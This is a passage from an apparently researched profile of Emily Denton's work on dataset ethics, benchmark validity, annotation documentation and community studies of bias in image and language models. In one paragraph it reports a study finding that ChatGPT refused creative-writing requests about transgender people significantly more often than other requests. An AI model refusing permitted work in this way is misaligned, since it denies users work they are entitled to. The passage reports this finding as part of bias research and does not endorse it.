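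ImageNet's creators soon removed such labels. They filtered the people categories by "safety" (whether a word is offensive) and "imageability" (whether a photograph could show it), two tests that Luccioni and Crawford (2024) discuss in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*. Nobody can see that a person is a debtor, for example. Filtering deals with the worst labels, but Luccioni and Crawford also object to any dataset that sorts people into fixed kinds by their looks, and no filter can fix that. The revision also came too late for other datasets that had borrowed from WordNet. Prabhu and Birhane found the same categories in several of them, and MIT withdrew one, Tiny Images. CIFAR-10, on which Denton had trained LAPGAN, is a labeled subset of Tiny Images.

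Kisel and colleagues, most of them at the Czech Technical University in Prague, later provided the best test of the history, though that was not their aim. They wanted to correct wrong labels in the 1,000-category version, and found that many of the errors came from the way Li's group had built the dataset. For example, WordNet defines one sense of "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but people also use the name for small wild cats of Central and South America, and many of the pictures show actual tigers. The Mechanical Turk workers had only to confirm or reject the label in front of them, and were not offered "tiger" as an alternative.

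Kisel and colleagues ran a newer model on the training pictures for "tiger cat". It classified 57.2% as tabby cats, 23.8% as tigers and 6.9% as tiger cats. Some of these classifications may be wrong, but the model recognized 99.2% of the pictures under "tiger", so the share of tigers is probably about right. This is good support for the claim that clicks can't determine what a label means when its wording is vague.

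ImageNet is still useful despite its labeling errors. Labels from earlier studies agreed for about a third of the validation images, which researchers normally use for testing, and nearly 94% of the original labels in that third were right. Those images are presumably the easiest. Kisel and colleagues call ImageNet's value "undeniable" and want to repair the dataset, though they note that some repairs would make new scores incomparable with old ones.

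*The agency of computer vision models as optical instruments*, a separate study of six vision benchmarks including ImageNet, also supports part of the history. It reports that the makers' choice of categories depended heavily on likely applications and on which pictures they could download, whatever justification they gave.

### What dataset papers leave out

Because ImageNet could be an unusual case, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) collected about 500 computer vision datasets for *Do Datasets Have Politics?* and took a sample of 113, which had 114 associated publications. They recorded 95 variables, including who the annotators were, what they earned, whether an ethics board had reviewed the work and whether the data was still available. They also read the publications to see what the writers praised, defended or left out.

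Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna concluded that dataset authors value efficiency over care, universality over context, impartiality over positionality, and work on models over work on data. Positionality here means acknowledging one's own standpoint and how it might affect the data, and the three describe theirs in the paper. A paper that values efficiency over care might explain how to get labels quickly and cheaply but not mention the annotators' pay. The LAPGAN paper had a similar gap in 2015, when a reviewer asked who Denton's volunteers were and recommended an ethics review.

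Still, a team that paid its annotators well may not have mentioned it, because conference papers are short. The study is therefore better evidence of what the field expects papers to report than of how research teams treated people. The authors also did not calculate a formal measure of agreement between the people coding the papers. This matters little for a variable such as whether a paper states the pay, but it matters more for the four trade-offs, because another reader could have found different themes in the same sentences.

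Scheuerman and Denton continued this line of research with *From Human to Data to Dataset* (2023), on how far one can trace the human subjects of vision datasets. *FACET* (2023), a benchmark for testing the fairness of vision models, cites the 2021 study, but the citation doesn't show that the study changed how the benchmark was made.

### How few datasets researchers use

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured what happens to datasets after release. In June 2021 they downloaded the records of Papers With Code, a catalog of papers, datasets and results that volunteers and Facebook AI Research maintained. They grouped papers by task, such as face recognition or machine translation, and calculated how unequally each group used the available datasets. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, with a correction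 for small samples:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n(n − 1)x̄)

Here n is the number of datasets, xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, and x̄ is the average number of uses per dataset. G is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. For a task with four datasets used 70, 10, 10 and 10 times, the differences add up to 360, the denominator is 600, and G is 0.60.

That was the median across tasks in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that G had risen by 0.113 since 2015. In the example, a rise of that size would take the leading dataset from about 62 uses to 70. Concentration rose more slowly in language processing, where the direction of the trend depended on the statistical model.

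They also counted how often researchers borrowed a dataset from another task:

| Field | Use of borrowed datasets, median task | Datasets made for the task itself, median task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Language processing | 27.4% | 76.0% |
| Methodology | 74.1% | 52.6% |

In a typical vision task, more than half of the datasets were made for that task, but researchers mostly used datasets made for other tasks. Image generation was an extreme case, with only 7.49% of papers evaluating models on datasets made for generating images. Denton's own GAN work fits the pattern, since it used CIFAR-10, which was made for classification.

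Datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses in this part of the study. Koch and colleagues assigned each dataset to the institution of its paper's last author, a crude but reasonable rule.

Koch and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating on a few datasets has benefits. When a rich institution pays for collection and labeling, poorer ones can use the result. A single agreed score also lets researchers see quickly whether a new method is better, without slower forms of review. Some concentration is necessary, because a benchmark is useful for comparison only if others have reported results on it. Borrowing can also be sensible, and the figures count researchers who adapted a dataset with new labels together with those who used it unchanged.

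The worry is that a few institutions will decide what the field works on. Of the eight leading face recognition datasets, four were funded only by corporations, the US military or the Chinese government, and they accounted for about a third of the uses. But Koch and colleagues say that proving such influence is beyond the scope of their study. Their finding of concentration seems solid, at least for the papers in the catalog, since it held up when they varied their assumptions.

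The study won a best paper award in the datasets and benchmarks track of the 2021 NeurIPS conference, according to AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). NeurIPS had recently created the track, which rewards work on data. Koch and colleagues welcomed it but doubted that this would be enough, because researchers were already making new datasets that few others used. They wanted significant funding for people at poorer institutions to build good datasets.

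### Benchmark scores and general ability

The most influential benchmarks also had broad names and were reputed to measure even more than those names suggested. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues, including Denton and Hanna, objected to treating a high score on a benchmark as progress towards general intelligence. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. They define a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric, as quoted in *AI off the Rails* by Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities.

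The argument is about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. "General" vision or language understanding has no clear boundary, so there is no complete list from which to draw a representative sample. A driving test, by contrast, has a fairly clear target, so an examiner can ask which situations it should include. More than a tenth of the categories in ImageNet's contest are breeds of dog, so they are not a representative sample of vision in general. Raji and colleagues make the same criticism of GLUE, a set of language tasks whose name stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation.

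AlexNet is a counterexample. ImageNet was a narrow and untidy test, but the method that won it in 2012 went on to dominate computer vision and language processing. A benchmark can therefore help show which methods are worth pursuing even if nobody can say exactly what it measures. Denton and coauthors suggested in 2020 that part of deep learning's spread might be a bandwagon effect, as in some earlier episodes in biology, but that seems unlikely to explain most of it. The argument is stronger against inferring from a score that a model can see or understand in general. It applies even to capable models, because a model that has learned a shortcut can get the same score as a capable one.

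Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks as a way to compare methods on a well-defined task. For anything broader, they recommend alternatives such as sets of tests for particular abilities, audits, and close study of a model's errors. Denton's counterfactual audits of the smile detector and the toxicity scorer are examples. The drawback is that such tests give many separate results instead of the simple ranking that did much to make benchmarks popular.

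Bender made the same criticism of tests for chatbots three years later. In The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024), she said she knew of no benchmark whose creators had established that it measured understanding. The Markup found that many of the tests came from amateur websites such as Wikihow and Reddit, and that Mechanical Turk workers had written questions for some tests of morals and ethics.

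### Recording who labeled the data

Denton's main practical proposal from these years concerns annotation, the labeling of data by people. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), by Mark Díaz, Denton and colleagues, first reviews research on paid online annotators. The problems it covers concern who the annotators are, since their experiences affect their labels, and their relationship with the platforms that employ them.

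If two deaf annotators judge a comment about deafness to be insulting and three annotators who are not deaf disagree, a developer who keeps only the majority answer will record the comment as harmless. The data used to train a model will then not show that the annotators disagreed, or that the deaf annotators were the ones who found the comment insulting.

CrowdWorkSheets gives developers questions to answer when they write the task, choose annotators and a platform, analyze the labels, and release and maintain the dataset. In the example, a developer would have to think about whose judgment the task needed before hiring anyone, and then about what to do with the disagreement. Denton also contributed to *Art Sheets for Art Datasets* (2021), a similar checklist for collections of artworks. It builds on the questionnaire in *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018.

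Answering such questions takes little work compared with building a dataset, and it would fill many of the gaps that Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna had found in published papers. But it relies on developers to answer honestly, and *CrowdWorkSheets* proposes a framework without testing whether it improves labels or pay. Denton and Hanna had raised a harder problem in 2020, citing the view that transparency is a Pyrrhic victory if nobody can act on what it reveals. For example, an annotator who learns from a completed form that the pay was too low still has no way to change it.

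## Studies of generative AI with communities and artists, 2022 to 2026

In May 2022 Denton returned to image generation, working with 13 co-authors on Imagen, a Google model that generates images from written descriptions. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) explains how the model works and why the team was not releasing it. In most of Denton's studies since then, the researchers have asked people what such models get wrong about them.

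### Imagen

Imagen uses T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text, to convert a description into numbers. A diffusion model uses those numbers to turn noise into a 64×64-pixel image, and two more diffusion models enlarge it to 256×256 and then 1024×1024 pixels. Like LAPGAN, which Saharia and colleagues cite, Imagen starts with a coarse image and adds finer detail.

At each step the model estimates the noise in the image twice, once with the description and once without it, and combines the two estimates:

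ε̃ = w · ε(z, c) + (1 − w) · ε(z)

Here z is the noisy image, c is the description and w is the guidance weight. If the estimates for a pixel are 0.3 with the description and 0.2 without it, a weight of 5 multiplies the difference by five and gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7. A high weight makes the image match the description better but can make its colors look unnatural. Saharia and colleagues reduced this problem by pulling extreme pixel values back towards the normal range at every step.

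One of LAPGAN's reviewers had wanted people to compare real and generated pictures side by side. Imagen's raters did this and picked the generated picture as more realistic about 39% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The figure rose to about 44% for pictures without people, so Imagen was worse at generating people than other subjects.

Imagen was trained on about 860 million captioned images, some 460 million from Google's internal datasets and 400 million from LAION-400M, a public collection taken from the web. Saharia and colleagues filtered pornography and toxic language out of only part of the data, and an outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in LAION-400M. The researchers' own small tests suggested that Imagen tended to depict people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes, but they gave no figures.

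They cite these problems, along with the risk of harassment and misinformation, as reasons for withholding the code and a public demo. They also "strongly caution" against putting text-to-image models in products without close attention to the training data. The paper presents this as the position of all its authors.

In February 2024, Google added Imagen 2 to its chatbot and to a public tool called ImageFX. Three weeks later, it stopped the chatbot from generating images of people, because the chatbot's attempts to show a variety of people had produced Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google released Imagen 3 later in 2024 and Imagen 4 in 2025.

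### Image models in South Asia

Saharia and colleagues had written that researchers lacked good tests for bias in text-to-image models and a vocabulary for the harms. In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and two Google colleagues, including Denton, looked for that vocabulary among 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. About half the participants were academics, and others worked in museums or the arts.

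Each participant attended two 90-minute focus groups with people from the same country. Between the sessions, participants suggested images to request, and the researchers turned these suggestions into 120 prompts. The researchers used four models, including Imagen, and randomly assigned each prompt to two of them. In the second session, participants discussed four pictures for each of four or five prompts.

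The models often failed to recognize a subject at all. They could imitate Monet and Picasso but not Sadequain, a famous Pakistani painter. For "Heer Ranjha", a Punjabi love story about a couple from the countryside, they produced a man dressed like a king and no woman.

Participants also objected to the models' defaults, which were sometimes Western and sometimes Indian. A request for a house of worship produced American-looking churches. A "South Asian family" looked Indian to Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants, and pictures of Bangladesh's Language Day, which commemorates protests for the Bengali language, contained Hindi text. One participant wrote that "India should not stand in for all of South Asia". Indian participants saw a similar hierarchy within India, with upper-caste, North Indian customs representing the whole country.

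Other pictures repeated stereotypes. A participant who had hoped to see Peshawar's markets and old woodwork got a dusty street with a few rickshaws. A Dalit academic, from the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, said that pictures of Dalit life showed dirt and hardship but none of the community's songs or celebrations.

The participants disagreed about the remedy. Some hoped AI could draw attention to neglected folk art. Another feared easy copies of kalamkari, a traditional textile art, would hurt the people who make it, and one wondered whether it was better to opt out altogether.

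The study is good evidence that these failures occur and of why they matter to people, but four pictures per prompt are far too few to show how common they are. Participants had to speak English, and Qadri and colleagues think the group probably leaned towards the urban upper class. Participants from an oppressed caste described the stereotypes about Dalits in depth, while others did not mention them, so a different 36 people might well have produced a different list of failures.

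### Counting stereotypes

Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, again including Denton and Qadri, took the opposite approach in *ViSAGe* (2024). They started with SeeGULL, a list of stereotypes about nationalities, and kept the 385 of its 1,994 attributes that annotators agreed a picture could show, such as "sombrero" but not "kind". They then used Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose weights anyone could download, to generate 15 pictures for each of 135 identity groups.

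Three annotators checked each picture for the stereotypes on the list and for an equal number of randomly chosen attributes. The main measure is a ratio:

θ = L(stereotypical) / L(random)

L is the share of checks in which an annotator said that the attribute was present. On average, stereotypical attributes were three times as likely to appear as random ones. The results for individual groups vary widely:

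| Label in the results | Stereotypical attributes | Random attributes | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nigerian | 8% | less than 1% | 27.30 |
| Indian | 15% | 1% | 12.08 |
| Bangladesh | 26% | 3% | 7.38 |
| Nepali | 32% | 5% | 5.94 |
| Pakistani | 17% | 9% | 1.88 |
| France | 6% | 7% | 0.89 |
| Nepal | 3% | 4% | 0.62 |

The ratio doesn't reliably show which group was stereotyped most. India's ratio is higher than Bangladesh's because random attributes almost never appeared in the pictures of Indians, even though annotators found stereotypes more often in the pictures of Bangladeshis. "Nepali" and "Nepal" presumably describe the same people but have opposite results, which suggests that the ratio depends heavily on the wording and on which attributes are listed. The overall average is more reliable than any ranking of countries.

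Jha and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could overcome a stereotype. They used a model to measure the similarity between sets of pictures, with 1 meaning identical. Pictures of "a Bangladeshi person" had a similarity of 0.950 to pictures from stereotypical prompts, such as one for a poor Bangladeshi, and 0.924 to pictures from non-stereotypical prompts, such as one for a rich Bangladeshi. For 121 of the 135 groups, pictures from prompts that named only the group were closer to the stereotypical pictures than to the non-stereotypical ones.

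They conclude that this pull is stronger for the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But the Swiss scores are 0.883 and 0.834, a wider gap than Bangladesh's. The clearer difference is that the pictures of Bangladeshis all look alike, whatever the prompt. That could partly be because the measuring model is worse at telling apart people who appear less often in its training data.

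Both studies found that image models associate South Asia with poverty. Annotators identified "poor" in about half of their checks of Bangladeshi pictures, and Bangladeshi participants in the focus groups had complained about "shabby and old households". The annotators' count adds good evidence that this complaint applied to more than a few unrepresentative pictures.

*ViSAGe* could not have discovered that generated images depict India's neighbors as Indian. It would count an Indian-looking sari on a Bangladeshi woman only if that detail were already on its list and an annotator recognized it. The annotators identified with different nationalities but all lived in the United States, and the South Asian participants had warned that outsiders would miss such mistakes. *CrowdWorkSheets* had advised developers in 2022 to consider whose judgment a labeling task needs.

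Counting stereotypes also doesn't show which ones are harmful. Jha and colleagues write that not every stereotypical attribute is undesirable and that it depends on how people use the model. *Towards Globally Responsible Generative AI Benchmarks* (2023), a workshop paper listed on Denton's older Google Research page, suggests combining the approaches by having communities help write the prompts and take part at several stages of an evaluation. Involving communities before counting seems right, since interviews can find a failure that nobody thought to count.

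### Disability

For *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, Qadri and colleagues, 2024), Denton and four co-authors held eight focus groups with 25 people with disabilities. Participants found that image models kept producing the same stock figure for each disability, and they disliked having to write elaborate prompts to get any variety. They suggested that models produce several different pictures for each request and that people include the prompt when they share a picture.

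Later counts also support these interviews. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) reports that nearly 100% of the pictures generated for "a person with a disability" contained a wheelchair. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which four popular models disproportionately showed disabled people as elderly, sad and in wheelchairs.

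Telling the model to leave out wheelchairs is an easy way to reduce how often they appear, but many disabilities are invisible, so a picture without any equipment may not seem to show disability at all. Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, found that participants wanted the people in the pictures to "look" disabled, which sometimes led them back to stereotypes. There may be no single picture that shows disability clearly and avoids stereotypes, which is a good argument for showing several.

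Denton also worked on *"I wouldn't say offensive but..."* (2023), led by Vinitha Gadiraju, in which 56 people with disabilities questioned a chatbot in 19 focus groups. They rarely called its answers toxic and more often noticed subtle stereotypes, such as "inspiration porn", which treats disabled people as inspiring for living ordinary lives, and stories in which a non-disabled person rescues a disabled person. A toxicity score like the one Denton and colleagues had tested in 2020 would probably miss these stereotypes because the language is friendly.

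### Language models and trans and nonbinary people

Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, went further in turning what people said into something developers could test. They first tried out chatbots and read real users' prompts. They then surveyed 120 trans and nonbinary people in the United States and held five workshops in which 20 experts from the community sorted harmful behaviors into categories. Denton was the last of six authors.

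The final list groups the behaviors by the five kinds of harm from Renee Shelby's earlier work. More than half are representational harms, such as refusing to discuss trans people or reducing them to their identity. In one early trial, a chatbot suggested five plots for a play about a transgender man named Alex, and all five were about his gender. When the prompt left out the word "transgender", none of the plots was about his gender. The comparison was a small counterfactual audit, like those Denton had run on smiling faces.

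Ungless and colleagues distinguish between harms in a single answer, such as a slur, and harms that appear only across many answers. For example, one story about a thin trans woman is fine, but if a model almost never writes about fat trans women, it has a problem that its individual users can't see. Interviews can identify this second kind of harm, but establishing whether a model causes it requires counting across many answers.

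Ungless and colleagues tried this on seven behaviors, using 972 creative-writing prompts and five models. ChatGPT was the only model significantly more likely to refuse requests about transgender people than about others. The models are now old, and Google's Gemini Pro graded the answers, including its own. People checked only about 2% of the grades, and Ungless and colleagues call the test a "toy example".

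The survey is more useful as a record of what the community wants. Of 104 people who answered a question about stories with trans characters, 59 said that transition should be the explicit focus less than half the time, and only five said more than half. Respondents disagreed widely about how a model should handle slurs. On contested issues such as bathroom access, the most common answer was that a model should present both sides but endorse the one that favors trans and nonbinary people. Other users will want something else, and developers can't use a survey of one community to decide whose preferences to follow.

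### Artists and historians of the Persian Gulf

In *Dialogue with the Machine and Dialogue with the Art World*, Qadri, Mirowski and colleagues (2024) brought in people who could judge a picture by its place in art history. They drew on the sociologist Howard Becker, who argued that art comes from an "art world" of critics, curators, suppliers and audiences as well as artists. Most tests of AI art instead assess only the picture or whether an artist finds the tool useful.

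The study paired three artists with three commentators: a museum curator and two historians. After a first workshop, the artists worked with any image models they liked, kept a record of what they did and met the commentators along the way. The artists and commentators then discussed the results in a second workshop. The experiment lasted eight weeks, according to Denton's current Google Research page.

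One artist wanted to depict an Iranian woman but found museum collections too limited. The artist trained one model on Instagram photographs, one on historical photographs from an archive of women's lives and one on traditional Iranian paintings, then combined the three to create a character. This led the artist to propose a shared library of images that anyone could add to and correct, like Wikipedia.

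The art historian was uncomfortable with collecting ever more data, and asked whether it might be "OK for Iran to have these secrets". The historian and another artist worked out a different kind of library, which only certain people could use. Using a benchmark that rewards a model for knowing more about Iran means assuming that Iranians want this. Two of the three artists here both wanted better pictures but came to nearly opposite views about access.

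The third artist put protest slogans such as "Woman, Life, Freedom" onto generated carpets and ceramics. The lettering looked woven into the carpet, but it was gibberish. The commentators thought it resembled the fake Arabic-looking script used as decoration in European paintings. In an artwork about who gets to define Persian culture, that resemblance made the mistake much worse than the spelling error an ordinary test would record.

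The study included only three artists, whom the researchers found through personal contacts. The group's expertise was mainly in Iran, so the study provides little evidence about the Arab side of the Gulf. It also had no comparison group of artists working without commentators, so it is hard to know how much the conversations changed the art. The method is too slow to repeat for every new model, but it can help researchers decide what to look for in faster tests.

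### How much power participants have

Several participants from this project became co-authors of the paper, and the artists chose their own tools. The South Asian participants had less control. They suggested prompts, but Google's researchers generated and selected the pictures, which is why Qadri and colleagues called that study "community-centered" rather than "participatory". The trans and nonbinary experts voted on which harms developers should tackle first, but could not make companies follow their advice.

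Denton took up this problem with Eric Corbett, Sheena Erete and others in *Towards Equitable Community-Industry Collaborations* (2025). They held design workshops with 18 people from community nonprofits that had worked with technology companies. According to the abstract on Denton's page, four things shaped the participants' experience of working with the companies: differences in organizational culture, how the partners "set the table" for the work, relationships during the project, and how the collaboration felt.

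Corbett, Denton and their co-authors connect these to the power structures between companies and nonprofits, and suggest reflective practices to make collaborations fairer. Reflection may well prevent some bad behavior, but it leaves the company's power intact because it doesn't give the nonprofit a say over the budget or a veto over the product.

### Papers from 2026

The most recent dated paper, from March 2026, lists Denton at Google Research without a job title. The biography that gives their current title and team is undated.

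*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026), which has Denton as one of its 19 authors, divides cultural intelligence into three abilities. A model must first detect when culture matters to a request, as it does for tipping a driver in Japan but not for the boiling point of water. It must then identify which culture is relevant, for instance when a user with an American internet address calls their home a "flat". Finally, its answer must be accurate, reflect the variety within that culture and suit local manners.

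Dev and colleagues name failures that the South Asian participants had described. Generating Hindi text for Bangladesh's Language Day is a failure to identify the right culture, and showing Peshawar as nothing but dust is a lack of variety. They also list safety among the risks, because safeguards designed for one culture may miss content that is offensive in another.

In 2021 Denton co-wrote a criticism of benchmarks that claim to measure abilities as broad as "general" vision. The new framework addresses part of that criticism by defining cultural intelligence before choosing how to measure it. But culture has no clearer boundary than vision, and Dev and colleagues say that their list of topics, from hairstyles to founding myths, is only illustrative. They compiled it from existing benchmarks, academic literature and a language model's suggestions, and some of them then reviewed it. Communities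 had no part in this step, which is odd after several years of studies showing what outsiders overlook.

In another recent paper listed on their Google Research page, Denton and their co-authors criticize the habit of comparing generative AI to the printing press, steam power or electricity without saying which property the technologies share. They argue that these vague analogies lead to imprecise governance, because policymakers end up regulating the wrong property of the system.

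They propose describing each technology by where it affects knowledge, the logic that organizes its material and the mechanism that carries out that logic. For example, a search index points readers to documents, while a chatbot infers an answer. A language model relies on a statistical consensus in its data instead of the editorial authority behind an encyclopedia. The framework is meant to distinguish consequences of the mechanism itself from those that designers and institutions can still change.

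That would be useful to a regulator, who has a better chance of changing the second kind. The two kinds may be hard to tell apart in practice. For instance, many chatbots now search the web and link to what they find, so being unable to trace information to its source may not be a consequence of inference, even though it seems like one.
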